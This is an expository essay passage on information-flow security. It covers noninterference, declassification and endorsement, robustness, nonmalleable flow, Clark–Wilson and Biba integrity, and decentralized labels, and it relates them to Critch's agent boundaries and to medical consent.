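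Probabilistic noninterference compares probabilities instead of possibilities. It requires, roughly, that High's behaviour not change the probability of anything Low might see. The PIN machine fails this test because it prints 1234 about half the time if that is the PIN and once in 20,000 times if it isn't. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) develops a logic for this definition, which Gray had introduced earlier.

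Some choices, such as what a Trojan horse will try, don't have sensible probabilities. Gray and Syverson assign these choices to an adversary who makes them before the system starts, so that everything afterwards is purely a matter of chance. They also count the absence of a new signal as an input, because silence at an agreed time can carry a message. They describe the result as an ideal, since real systems are too complex to meet it and still perform their functions.

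Probabilistic noninterference is the closest of these definitions to Critch's, because his world contains chance. The equivalence described above also holds for it. Infiltration is zero under every distribution exactly when the probabilities of the next V and A depend only on the present V, A and P.

### Correlation without a leak

McLean's main objection to definitions based on statistics is that they can produce false positives. Suppose a system keeps a secret audit file of everything Low users write, and always writes the audit copy before the Low file in case it crashes. What will appear in the Low file can then be predicted from the secret file, so this counts as a leak from High to Low under a definition that forbids statistical dependence, even though the Low user's own decision caused both entries. McLean concludes that a breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence.

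McLean's own proposal, the Flow Model, tests whether High's past helps to predict what Low sees next once Low's whole past is known. This arguably handles the audit file, because Low's earlier values are already enough to predict the next one. McLean doesn't claim that it handles every such case. It works only if the recorded variables are enough to distinguish cause from coincidence.

Critch's measures use only the present, not the whole past, but in principle they avoid the problem because his four parts include everything in the world. Whatever will cause both entries must already exist somewhere, and if it is in the environment, conditioning on E accounts for it. In practice, nobody records everything. Suppose a receptionist phones a patient, who notes the appointment in a private diary, and an hour later the receptionist posts it on the clinic's screen. An investigator who recorded only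 the diary and the screen would find that the diary predicts the screen, and might conclude that someone had read the diary.

McLean also found a leak that noninterference misses. A program computes a secret encryption key from a public number, and a second output repeats the key to Low. No High user has typed anything, so the purge has nothing to delete and the system passes. Noninterference protects secrets that enter a system from High but not secrets that the system computes, and many of an agent's secrets are computed. McLean's solution is to treat the program as one of High's inputs. Purging the program removes the key and changes Low's output, which reveals the leak.

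Critch's exfiltration catches some of these leaks without any such adjustment, because it depends on the state of the viscera, regardless of who put it there. But it misses leaks of anything that E already determines. Suppose an analyst spends a week working out a forecast that published figures and a standard method completely determine. Once E is known, no uncertainty remains about the forecast, so if a rival reads it over her shoulder, the exfiltration is zero bits even though the rival has gained the result of a week's work.

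## Declassification and endorsement: permitted crossings

A cash machine that checks a PIN violates noninterference. If someone types 1234, the machine responds differently depending on whether the PIN is 1234 or 5678, so a secret affects what an outsider sees. With 10,000 equally likely PINs, one guess reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average. But a machine that leaked nothing would have to treat right and wrong PINs alike, which would make it useless. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives other examples, such as publishing the average from a database of secret salaries, or releasing information once a buyer has paid for it.

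Security researchers call a deliberate release of this kind declassification, because it lowers the secrecy label on information so that the information may leave. Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, raises the integrity label on information from outside so that those inside may rely on it. The sealed agent described earlier needs both if it is to see and act. But once a designer has made an exception, an attacker may be able to get other information through it.

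### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify definitions of safe release by which aspect of the release they restrict.

- **What** information gets out. A policy might let observers learn whether a secret number is odd or even. They could then distinguish 3 from 4 but not 3 from 5.
- **Who** controls the release, including anyone who can influence it indirectly.
- **Where** in the system it happens. This can mean the levels that information must pass through on its way out, or the lines of a program that may release it.
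- **When** it happens. A seller might release a software key only after payment, or a designer might require that no attacker can extract a secret in a feasible amount of time.

A policy that covers only one of these dimensions leaves gaps. Suppose a shop may log four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose which four can get all sixteen digits in four purchases. Similarly, a policy that covers only what the machine can reveal would have to treat the PIN check as equivalent to publishing the PIN, since 9,999 guesses are always enough to determine it. Such a policy leaves out the limit on attempts, which is what protects the PIN. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, argue that designers have to combine defences along the different dimensions to prevent laundering, the use of a legitimate release to extract secrets it was never meant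 to cover.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose some principles for checking whether a definition of safe release is sensible. The main ones are:

- **Semantic consistency:** replacing a part of a program that declassifies nothing with an equivalent part doesn't change whether the program is secure.
- **Conservativity:** a program with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
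- **Monotonicity of release:** adding a declassification can't make a secure program insecure.
- **Non-occlusion:** a declassification can't hide some other leak.

Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate the need for non-occlusion with a deliberately naive definition. It counts a program as secure if, for any two runs that differ only in their secrets, either the public results match or at least one run performs a declassification. This definition satisfies the other three principles, but it would accept a program that releases one harmless digit and then publishes the whole payroll. They don't insist that every definition satisfy every principle, but they treat a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability. They found several anomalies in their own earlier work by checking it against the principles.

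### An average that reveals one salary

Suppose three employees earn 40, 60 and 80 thousand a year, and a program may publish the average, which is 60. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an attack on such a program in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The attacker overwrites all three salaries with the first one before the program computes the average, so the program publishes 40, the first employee's salary. The line that performs the release is unchanged, so an auditor who read only that line would find nothing wrong.

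Their definition, delimited release, rejects the attack. It treats each expression that the programmer has marked for declassification as an escape hatch. With just two levels, secret and public, a program satisfies delimited release if the following holds for every two starting states M₁ and M₂ that have the same public data:

if every escape hatch has the same value in M₁ as in M₂, then the program produces the same public results from M₁ as from M₂.

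Let M₁ contain the salaries 40, 60 and 80, and let M₂ contain 60, 40 and 80. The only escape hatch is the average, which is 60 in both. The attacker's program publishes 40 from M₁ and 60 from M₂, so it fails. The honest program publishes 60 from both, and it passes for this and every other pair of states because it publishes only the average.

This works because the definition uses the value of the hatch in the starting state, before the program overwrites anything. Lux and Mantel (2009) compared approaches that restrict what a program may declassify and found that similar notation could have significantly different meanings. An instruction to "declassify the average" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which moment's salaries to average.

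Sabelfeld and Myers enforce delimited release with an automatic check that rejects any program that changes a variable before using it in a declassification. The check is stricter than the definition of delimited release. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then releases the result, even though this reveals less than releasing the original number.

Delimited release enforces even an unwise policy. The employees who earn 60 and 80 can pool their salaries and subtract them from three times the published average to get the third employee's salary, 40. The definition also can't express a policy that allows the release of either of two secrets but not both, because it treats every escape hatch as open. It also violates the non-occlusion principle. An expression declassified in a branch that never runs still counts as an escape hatch, so the program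 can leak that expression elsewhere and still satisfy the definition.

### Keeping the attacker's hands off the release

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to address who controls a release of information. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain it as requiring that attackers not affect what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An active attacker, who interferes with the system, then learns no more than a passive one, who only watches.

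In one example, a program publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker could control whether the release happens by setting x, or control what the program releases by copying another secret into z. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, and anyone checking the program has to consider only what it reveals when nobody interferes.

A precise test uses four runs, combining each of two possible secrets with each of two possible attacks. If the attacker can't distinguish the secrets using one attack, he must not be able to distinguish them using the other. This requires more than access control, which can stop an attacker from declassifying information himself but not from influencing someone else's declassification.

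Robustness and delimited release prevent different leaks. If a payroll clerk whom the policy trusts writes the program that overwrites the salaries, robust declassification accepts it because no attacker had any influence, while delimited release rejects it no matter who wrote it. For the card number, a limit of four digits per purchase restricts what the shop logs, but robustness stops the attacker from choosing the digits.

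Taken strictly, robustness also rules out the PIN check, because the person at the keypad is untrusted and his guess determines which fact about the PIN the machine reveals. The designer therefore has to endorse the guess, which means allowing it to influence the release despite its source. Myers and colleagues call the resulting weaker guarantee "qualified robustness". It gives untrusted parties a limited ability to affect what the program releases, through the values it endorses.

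### The rival's bid plus one

Endorsement can be abused as well. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer they both trust. Alice bids 100, with a label that lets nobody open the bid unless she and Bob both agree. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can no longer change it on her own, and sends it to both of them still sealed. Bob then makes his own sealed bid by adding one to Alice's without reading it. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

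Some encryption schemes let someone add one to an encrypted number without reading the number. Cryptographers call a scheme malleable if someone can turn the encrypted form of one value into the encrypted form of a related value without decrypting it.

Bob learned nothing before the auctioneer opened the bids, and he didn't alter Alice's bid. The final release also satisfies the usual rules for robust declassification, because the auctioneer had endorsed both bids by then. Cecchetti and colleagues trace the fault to the endorsement of Bob's bid, which contained information that Bob couldn't read. Their remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse information only if whoever provided it could have read it.

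In the auction, this means labelling Alice's bid as secret to Alice alone and Bob's as secret to Bob alone. Because Bob can then read everything in his own bid, he is not allowed to copy Alice's bid into it. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) points out that the original label, under which neither bidder could read a bid alone, was more restrictive but made the auction less secure.

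A password checker can have the same fault. If the programmer labels the guess as secret, the rules allow faulty or malicious code to pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. Someone who doesn't know the password can then log in.

Cecchetti and colleagues combine robust declassification and transparent endorsement in a condition they call nonmalleable information flow. Information can be declassified only if it has enough integrity that an attacker can't influence the release, and endorsed only if its secrecy is low enough that whoever supplied it could have read it. In their programming language, information that an attacker can influence but not read, such as Bob's copied bid, can be neither declassified nor endorsed.

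The two conditions can't simply be added together, because a PIN guess that the machine has endorsed should affect what the machine later reveals. Nonmalleable flow allows for this by taking earlier downgrades into account. Roughly, if two attacks have produced the same endorsed values so far, switching between them must not change what the next declassification reveals. Likewise, if two secrets have produced the same released values so far, switching between them must not change how much influence the next endorsement gives an attacker.

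The formal definition also has to exclude what Cecchetti and colleagues call inept attacks. Suppose a program uses a secret to choose between two values supplied by an attacker, then publishes the chosen value. An attacker who supplies the same value for both learns nothing, but only because he attacked badly. Without the exclusion, the program would seem to give him control over the release.

Kanniwadi and Myers consider this exclusion too complex, and object that the 2017 definition depends on where downgrading appears in the code, when it should depend only on how the program behaves. Their own definition compares attackers who can maul with attackers who can't. To maul is to change untrusted data in a way that depends on other data, including secrets the attacker can't see. A program is secure if, for every attack by a mauler, some attack by a non-mauler gives the same results on every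 input. No non-mauler can match Bob's attack, because he bids 101 if Alice bids 100 and 251 if she bids 250, and a bid chosen independently of hers can't do both.

### Alex, Bailey and consent

Critch faces a problem similar to the one facing the designer of the PIN check, because living things sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he imagines two single-celled paramecia named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens up to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating while doing this, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, Critch counts the exchange as a crossing of Bailey's boundary but not a violation.

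Infiltration alone doesn't capture this distinction. DNA that bypasses the senses adds the same number of bits whether Bailey let it in or a virus injected it. The two cases differ in how the opening came about. Declassification is similar in that it changes a value's label but not the value. A drug has much the same effect on a patient's body whether she agreed to take it or someone slipped it into her tea.

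This suggests an analogy, though it is an inference rather than a published result. Consenting to disclosure is like declassification, and accepting advice or treatment is like endorsement. Bailey does both at once, since Bailey's DNA goes out and Alex's comes in.

Consider a patient who lets a clinic send blood-test results to her employer. Her consent should specify which results she means, whether they go to her manager or only to the company doctor, and when the permission expires. It should also be clear that she, and not the employer, controls the decision. The ambiguity that Lux and Mantel found in programs arises here too, because "my results" could mean the ones on file today or any that the clinic adds later. (Some information belongs to several people who don't trust each other, which raises the separate question of who owns the right to release it.)

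Transparent endorsement also has a counterpart. Suppose the patient asks another doctor for a second opinion, and the clinic's software fills in the second doctor's form by copying the original diagnosis from a sealed file he has never seen. The form has his name on it, so the patient takes it as independent confirmation. She has made the same mistake as the auctioneer, by crediting someone with information he couldn't have read. The diagnosis may well be correct, but she still has only one doctor's opinion.

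### Manipulated consent

Under Critch's condition, the swindler who talks the pensioner out of her savings may not have violated her boundary, because he left her decision rule operating and it produced the transfer. Critch links his idea to respect for autonomy and to the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, so he presumably wouldn't want to count this as consent. But his condition needs something more to exclude it.

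Robustness could fill the gap by requiring that an untrusted party not influence what a person releases. Taken strictly, this would rule out nearly all consent. The pensioner would have told a genuine bank clerk her account number only if he had asked for it, so his request influenced the disclosure. The qualified version is more promising because it would let her endorse certain inputs, such as a plain request and the relevant facts, and require that nothing else the other party does affect what she releases.

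People could use this criterion in practice. Suppose a hospital wants patients to share their records with a drug company. It prepares two forms with the same request and the same facts, but one has the consent box already ticked. The hospital gives each patient one of the forms at random, and 30% agree when the box is empty but 70% agree when it is ticked. Leaving aside chance variation, at least 40% of patients would have decided differently with the other form. The ticked box therefore influenced the release, although it gave nobody a reason to agree. The hospital can discover this without determining what each patient really wants.

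The experiment doesn't identify which patients the box influenced. Equal rates wouldn't prove that the consent was robust either, because the box might persuade some patients and deter as many others.

Deciding which inputs a person has properly endorsed is a harder problem. If the policy endorsed every true statement, a salesman who mentions only a product's advantages would pass the test, so the policy has to cover omissions too. The swindler gets himself endorsed by claiming to work for the pensioner's bank. She believes him and then treats everything he tells her as trustworthy.

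Sabelfeld and Sands suggest requiring that untrusted data not influence the decision to endorse, a condition they call robust endorsement. The pensioner could meet this condition by hanging up and ringing the number printed on her bank card, instead of judging the caller by how convincing he sounds. Businesses often formalize such checks as certified procedures for upgrading inputs, which Clark and Wilson's model describes.

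### When the input changes the person who consents

Suppose a patient agrees to take a sedative and, while drowsy, signs a form releasing her records. Her own decision rule accepted the sedative and then, altered by it, produced the signature. If Critch's condition applies separately to each step, neither step violates it. Nonmalleable flow doesn't clearly exclude the signature either, because it is designed to let endorsed inputs influence later releases.

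Programs mostly avoid this problem because their designers decide in advance who has the authority to downgrade what. Cecchetti and colleagues fix that authority in their language and leave to future work the question of how it could safely change while a program runs. Critch's agents lack this protection because their decision rules can depend on what they have learned and stored in their viscera, so anything an agent lets in may change what it lets in next.

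In the salary example, the attacker changed the data that a permission covered before using the permission. Someone could similarly alter the patient's judgment with a sedative before asking for her permission. Delimited release solves the salary problem by going back to the starting values. The equivalent for consent would be to rely on her judgment from before she took the sedative, which a hospital can do by getting her signature first. The hospital could also treat her acceptance of the drug as covering only its effect on her pain, with no bearing on what she may later disclose.

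This works for a sedative because there is an obvious earlier state to return to, and most people would agree that her judgment was better then. It works less well for changes that take years. A recruit to a cult may accept each new demand only because accepting the previous ones has changed him, and by the end he may agree to things that would have horrified him at the start. A policy that always deferred to a person's original judgment would protect the recruit, but it would also stop a student from acting on anything her education had taught her to value.

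Critch's definition of a living system helps only a little. It requires the system to keep itself going as a decision-maker, so an input that destroyed its ability to decide would clearly count as damage. But the cult member still makes decisions, and may defend his new boundary more fiercely than the old one. To classify his conversion as a violation, we would need a criterion for which changes to a decision rule are legitimate, and none of these definitions of safe downgrading provides one.

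## Clark–Wilson and why integrity is not confidentiality reversed

Companies face an easier version of this problem whenever someone changes their accounts. They too have to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and security levels don't help much. In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared commercial and military security policies. They argued that businesses mostly need correct records, which models built to protect military secrets don't ensure. A bank suffers if outsiders read its customers' balances, but it can't operate if the balances are wrong. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

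Karger and colleagues identify two main ideas in the model. Well-formed transactions change data only through procedures that keep it consistent. Separation of duty splits a task between people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Armed forces use the same precaution for nuclear weapons by requiring two people to turn separate keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

### Nine rules and one purchase

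Clark and Wilson divide data into constrained data items, which the policy protects, and unconstrained data items, which it doesn't. A bank balance is constrained, and a number someone has just typed is unconstrained. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained items are in a valid state. A transformation procedure changes them from one valid state to another.

What counts as valid depends on the business. In an example from the University of Illinois lecture slides *Integrity Policies* (2009), today's balance must equal yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. If an account held $500 yesterday and has since had $200 deposited and $50 withdrawn, it must now hold $650.

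Suppose a buyer at the small firm with the payroll file orders 20 chairs at $50 each. A storekeeper records what arrives, and a bookkeeper pays. The order, the delivery record and the payment ledger are constrained items, while the supplier's delivery note and invoice are unconstrained. The constraint is that the firm never records more chairs delivered than ordered, and never pays more than the agreed price of the chairs delivered.

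Only 18 chairs arrive, although the delivery note and the invoice both list 20. The storekeeper counts the chairs and enters 18. The payment procedure calculates that the firm owes $900, so it rejects the invoice for $1,000 and pays once the supplier sends a correct one.

Clark and Wilson's model has five certification rules (C), which people have to check, and four enforcement rules (E), which the computer applies. Each rule stops or exposes a different fraud in this purchase.

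| Rule | Requirement | What it stops or exposes |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must establish that all constrained items are valid | A payment for undelivered goods, already in the ledger when the firm adopted the rules |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid items into valid items | A payment procedure that pays twice for one delivery |
| E1 | Only a procedure certified for an item may change it | The bookkeeper opens the ledger in a text editor and adds a payment |
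| E2 | A user may run a procedure only on the data listed for that user and procedure | The buyer runs the payment procedure |
| C3 | The list of who may run what must separate duties | One clerk invents an order, records its delivery and pays a friend |
| E3 | The system must authenticate anyone who tries to run a procedure | The buyer records a delivery under the storekeeper's name |
| C4 | Every procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did, in a log that nobody can erase | The bookkeeper denies having made a payment |
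| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data must either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it | The supplier bills for 20 chairs after delivering 18 |
| E4 | Only a procedure's certifier may change its lists, and the certifier may never run it | A programmer certifies a procedure that pays his own account, then runs it |

Each entry in the E2 lists is a triple of a user, a procedure and a set of data. For example, one triple lets the bookkeeper run the payment procedure on the order, the delivery record and the ledger. Bell–LaPadula and Biba use only pairs of a subject and an object, so they can't easily express the rule that the bookkeeper may change the ledger with this procedure but not with a text editor.

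C5 is a form of endorsement. According to the University of Illinois slides, a trusted person certifies the method for upgrading untrusted data, not the data itself. The firm therefore doesn't need a manager to vouch for every invoice.

The rules still allow some frauds. If the buyer and the storekeeper collude, they can record 20 chairs that never existed, and the bookkeeper will pay for them without breaking any rule. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if the storekeeper signs whatever the buyer gives her. Li, Mao and Zdancewic note in *Information Integrity Policies* that separation of duty is useful only if the two parties are, in some sense, noninterfering.

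Computers can also undermine the separation. The Illinois slides describe a way to implement the model on Unix by giving each transformation procedure its own locked account, which nobody can log in to. But Unix's administrator account, root, can assume the identity of any other account. Whoever controls root can therefore both certify procedures and run them, which E4 forbids. According to the slides, only a change in the nature of root would fix this.

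Karger and colleagues' more basic complaint is that C2 requires someone to certify that each procedure is valid, but Clark and Wilson don't explain how to decide this. Biba likewise doesn't explain which programs deserve a high integrity level.

### Corruption without a bad input

Certification has no obvious counterpart in Bell–LaPadula, which keeps secrets even if the programs that handle them are malicious. The reason, according to Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, is that a subject can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading any. The firm can keep the salaries from the lobby terminal just by stopping anything that has read the payroll file from writing to the lobby, but to keep them correct it also has to trust the payroll program to calculate them correctly.

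Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small program called Evil. It is supposed to store a file handle, the number a computer uses to refer to an open file, and return it later. Instead it subtracts the number from itself and returns zero. Only trustworthy data affected the result, so an information-flow check approves the program and labels the zero trustworthy.

Noninterference does not rule out the fault either, because no untrusted input can change the output of a program that always returns zero. Such a program would not harm confidentiality, since miscalculating a secret would, if anything, make it safer. Li and colleagues compare this to shredding a paper with secrets on it.

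An accidental bug can do the same damage, like the payroll clerk's typing error. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) therefore conclude in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that strong integrity requires a proof that the program is correct, which is often too hard to obtain.

Li and colleagues propose invariants as an addition to noninterference that is easier to enforce. An invariant is a condition φ on the data that must hold after the program runs if it held before. In a file system, for example, φ might require that no file have the date 32 June. A monitor can check φ after each operation and restore the old data if the check fails. This catches impossible values but not plausible wrong ones, such as 12 June when the right date is 13 June.

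### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider made the asymmetry exact by measuring it. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define contamination as the information that untrusted inputs contribute to trusted outputs, given the trusted inputs. The standard measure of leakage is the information that secret inputs contribute to public outputs, given the public inputs. In the notation used earlier for mutual information:

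- contamination = I(untrusted inputs; trusted outputs | trusted inputs);
- leakage = I(secret inputs; public outputs | public inputs).

Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns one into the other, so the two are exact duals.

Suppression is the information about the correct output that the actual output fails to convey. If T is the output that a specification requires and T* is the output that the program produces, suppression is the uncertainty about T that remains once T* is known. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish the two measures with three one-line programs, each of which should simply repeat a trusted bit t. Suppose that t, an untrusted bit u and a random bit n are independent coin tosses:

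| Output | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| t and u, side by side | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| t, flipped if n is 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| t, flipped if u is 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first program preserves all of t but adds something that shouldn't be there. The second has no untrusted input, yet its output reveals nothing about t. In the third, an attacker's bit enters and destroys the message.

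An ordinary bug can also cause suppression. One of Clarkson and Schneider's programs is meant to add ten numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the programmer starts the loop one place too late and omits the first. The program suppresses one bit, the omitted number, without any attacker. If the loop instead runs one place too far and adds a random bit that an attacker has left in memory, the program suppresses about 0.93 bits. The figure is slightly below one because some totals reveal the attacker's bit; a total of 0, for example, means that the bit was 0.

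Suppression has no useful dual for confidentiality. The dual would measure how far a program's public output falls short of the correct public output, which would not show whether secrets escaped. Clarkson and Schneider add that Clark–Wilson has no obvious dual either.

But when a program's only input is a secret, the information it leaks and the information it suppresses add up to the information in the secret. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diagnoses, which is three bits of information. A hospital that publishes only whether the diagnosis is among the first four leaks one bit and suppresses two. Suppressing those two bits protects the patient's privacy, but it also withholds the same two bits from anyone studying the patient's disease.

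Even together, contamination and suppression don't cover all of integrity. Suppose a thermostat's wires are crossed, so it heats the room when the room is warm and stops when the room is cold. No untrusted input affects it, so contamination is zero. Suppression is also zero, because anyone who knows about the wiring can work out the correct setting from the actual one. Clarkson and Schneider accept this consequence for programs, whose users can decode the output, but the people in the room would still be too hot or too cold even if they knew about the wiring.

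### In defence of Biba

None of this refutes Biba, who left internal faults to program verification and asked only how to keep others from subverting a subsystem that already works. The duality holds exactly for that purpose. Li and colleagues show that one system of integrity labels is the corresponding system of secrecy labels with the order reversed, and methods for tracking secrets can track untrusted data with little change.

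Biba's model also represents trust in a subject, through the subject's integrity level. According to the Purdue University lecture, his ring policy assumes that a subject can handle any input correctly, while strict integrity assumes only that it produces good data from good data. If the firm doesn't trust Evil, it can give the program a low level, so that everything the program writes counts as untrustworthy. Li and colleagues recommend a similar treatment for untrusted code. This works against a program that the firm already suspects, but not against a bug in one that it trusts.

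Later systems combine both kinds of rule. *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, by Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, treats Clark–Wilson partly as a question of flow between programs. Their largely automated tool looks for paths by which an untrusted program could influence a trusted one, such as a scheduled script that lets an ordinary user's program rewrite the login service's settings.

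In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld use one monitor to enforce both flow rules and invariants. The monitor checks each assignment for untrusted influence, and it checks the invariants before the program finishes by comparing the final data with the initial data. If an invariant fails, the monitor stops the program from finishing normally. The two kinds of policy remain separate, because no invariant of this kind can express the requirement that untrusted inputs have no influence.

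### Cancer, forgetting and food

Clarkson and Schneider's formula for contamination becomes Critch's formula for infiltration if the untrusted input is the environment (E), the trusted inputs are V, A and P, and the trusted outputs are the next V and A. The corresponding substitution turns leakage into exfiltration. Both correspondences are inferences from the definitions, not published results. Oddly, the passive boundary, P, counts as a trusted input even though the environment mostly controls it, which is why the swindler's voice adds nothing to infiltration.

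If the match is right, infiltration measures only the contamination part of integrity, and not all of that. It can't measure suppression that begins inside the agent, so a person's memory can slowly fail while their boundary stays perfect. Suppose an agent remembers one bit, and at each step noise in its own memory has a 1% chance of flipping that bit. The environment plays no part, so infiltration is zero at every step. After 100 steps, the memory has only about a 57% chance of being right, and it has lost about 0.99 bits of information.

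Redundancy would help this agent, but better sealing wouldn't. If the agent kept three copies of the bit and reset them all to the majority value after each step, it would have about a 97% chance of still being right after 100 steps. Clarkson and Schneider likewise treat error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message, as a defence against suppression. The majority reset happens inside the agent, so a policy about what crosses the agent's boundary doesn't cover it.

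A cancer that starts with a copying error in a cell is closer to the result of a bad transformation procedure. Purely as an illustration, one could treat the genome as a constrained item in Clark and Wilson's terms, cell division as the procedure, and the cell's own checks on its DNA as verification. The tumour then results from a failure of C2 that the checks under C1 didn't detect.

Outside influence can also repair the damage. If a friend reminds the forgetful person of an address, the correction arrives through the ears and infiltration stays at zero. If an implant wrote the same correction directly into the brain, infiltration would rise even though the memory became accurate. A patient who can't eat may depend on a drip that bypasses every normal way into the body. An agent needs food and teaching to keep its inside in working order, so a policy that minimized all inflow would harm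 the agent it was meant to protect.

Any fuller account of integrity for agents needs a standard for what the inside of an agent should be like. Birgisson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invariant that could provide one. A value invariant requires something to stay the same, which might suit a genome. A predicate invariant requires only that some condition keep holding, which suits body temperature because it can safely vary within a range. Applied to a mind, a value invariant would count all learning as damage. A predicate invariant would allow learning, but someone would have to write the condition.

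In Biba's example of a person, only certifying the person's "ability and desire to take proper care of himself" can block threats from within. Clark and Wilson's rule E4 would forbid the person to do this certifying himself. A person has to use his memory to judge whether it is sound, much as the programmer with root access both approves the payment procedure and runs it. A person can see a doctor, as a firm can hire an outside auditor, but whoever certifies a mind also gains some authority over what counts as damage to it.

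## Labels owned by several distrusting parties

A patient and her clinic may disagree about who should see her test results, and neither has to accept the other's view. Military levels can't represent this disagreement because one authority ranks every document and a subject whom everyone trusts handles declassification. Myers and Liskov (1997) removed both requirements in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. In their model, each party attaches its own policy to data and can later relax only its own policy. Alice's sealed bid in the auction described earlier had a label of this kind.

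### Ann, her clinic and her insurer

A principal is a party who can own a policy and act under it, such as a user, a group or a role. Each policy names its owner and the readers the owner permits. A label is a set of policies. A principal may read the labeled data only if every policy in the label permits that principal, so the effective readers are the intersection of the owners' lists.

Suppose a report about Ann has the label {Ann: Ann, Clinic; Clinic: Clinic, Insurer}. Each name before a colon is an owner, and the names after it are the readers that owner permits. Only the clinic appears on both lists, so only the clinic may read the report. The table shows what happens if one owner changes its policy.

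| Change to the original label | Ann permits | Clinic permits | Who may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ann, Clinic | Clinic, Insurer | Clinic |
| Ann adds Insurer | Ann, Clinic, Insurer | Clinic, Insurer | Clinic, Insurer |
| Ann withdraws her policy | anyone | Clinic, Insurer | Clinic, Insurer |
| Clinic adds Ann | Ann, Clinic | Ann, Clinic, Insurer | Ann, Clinic |

Under the original label, Ann can't read a report about herself, because the clinic didn't list her as a reader and she can't change the clinic's policy. The clinic can't show the report to the insurer until Ann agrees.

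Adding the insurer and withdrawing her policy produce the same readers, but they leave Ann in different positions. If she keeps her policy, the clinic still can't give the report to a newspaper. If she withdraws it, the clinic can. A label that merged the owners' lists into one would lose this difference. (Ownership doesn't stop a swindler from talking Ann into a change, which is the problem that robust declassification addresses.)

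### Acting for someone else

Myers and Liskov developed the model further in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000). One principal can act for another if it has all of the other's powers, including the power to read data and to relax policies. The relation is transitive, so if Carl can act for a manager who can act for Amy, Carl can act for Amy. Only the principal granting its powers needs to authorize the relation.

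Ann's permission can therefore extend further than she expects. If the insurer buys the clinic and gains the power to act for it, the insurer can read her report immediately, although she never listed the insurer. The basic relation transfers all of a principal's powers or none, but Myers and Liskov note that one could split it into separate powers to read and to declassify.

Unless an owner intervenes, data may move only to places with labels at least as restrictive as its own. More exactly, data labelled L₁ may move to a place labelled L₂ if, for every policy I in L₁, there is a single policy J in L₂ such that:

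- the owner of J is the owner of I or can act for the owner of I;
- everyone who may read under J may also read under I.

The rule requires a single new policy to be at least as strict as the old one. Suppose Ann permits only the clinic to read her data, and a program tries to replace her policy with two others that she would own, one permitting the clinic and the insurer, and the other permitting the clinic and her employer. Only the clinic is on both lists, so it is still the only permitted reader. But if a holding company later gained the power to act for both the insurer and the employer, it could read the data under the new policies and not under the old one. The rule therefore forbids the replacement. Myers and Liskov proved that the rule allows exactly the changes that stay safe whatever acts-for relations people add later.

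### Combining data

When a program combines data from two sources, the result gets every policy from both. Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, who prepares his tax return with a program called WebTax. His figures are labeled {Bob: Bob}. WebTax also uses a private database labeled {Preparer: Preparer}, where Preparer is the firm that supplies the program. Anything that WebTax computes from both is labeled {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, so nobody may read it.

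WebTax can still work with this data because, in this model, information is released only when it leaves the system. The firm has given WebTax authority to act for it, so the program can remove the firm's policy from the finished form and let Bob read it. It can't remove Bob's policy, so the firm never sees his income. The form reveals something about the database, and Bob could learn more by submitting many returns and comparing the results. Myers and Liskov suggest that the firm charge more for each form than the information it reveals is worth.

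The formal rule for declassification adds a set of policies, L_A, to the rule for moving data. For each principal whose authority the program has, L_A contains one policy that lists no readers. The program may change L₁ to L₂ if data could move from L₁ to the union of L₂ and L_A. The policies in L_A are at least as restrictive as any those principals have imposed, so L₂ only has to preserve the other principals' policies.

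Integrity labels reverse this structure. An integrity policy specifies an owner and a set of writers, and the owner guarantees that only those writers have affected the data. Anyone may add a writer, because that weakens the guarantee. Removing a writer or adding a new guarantee requires the owner's authority. These changes correspond to endorsement.

Suppose the clinic guarantees that only the laboratory has affected a blood result, and that only Ann has affected her reported weight. If a program calculates a drug dose from both, the clinic can guarantee that only the laboratory, Ann and the programmer have affected the dose. The programmer is included because Myers and Liskov give programs integrity labels too, which allows for faulty programs like Evil. The dose's label shows whose mistakes could have made the dose wrong, but not whether it is wrong.

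### What the implementations taught

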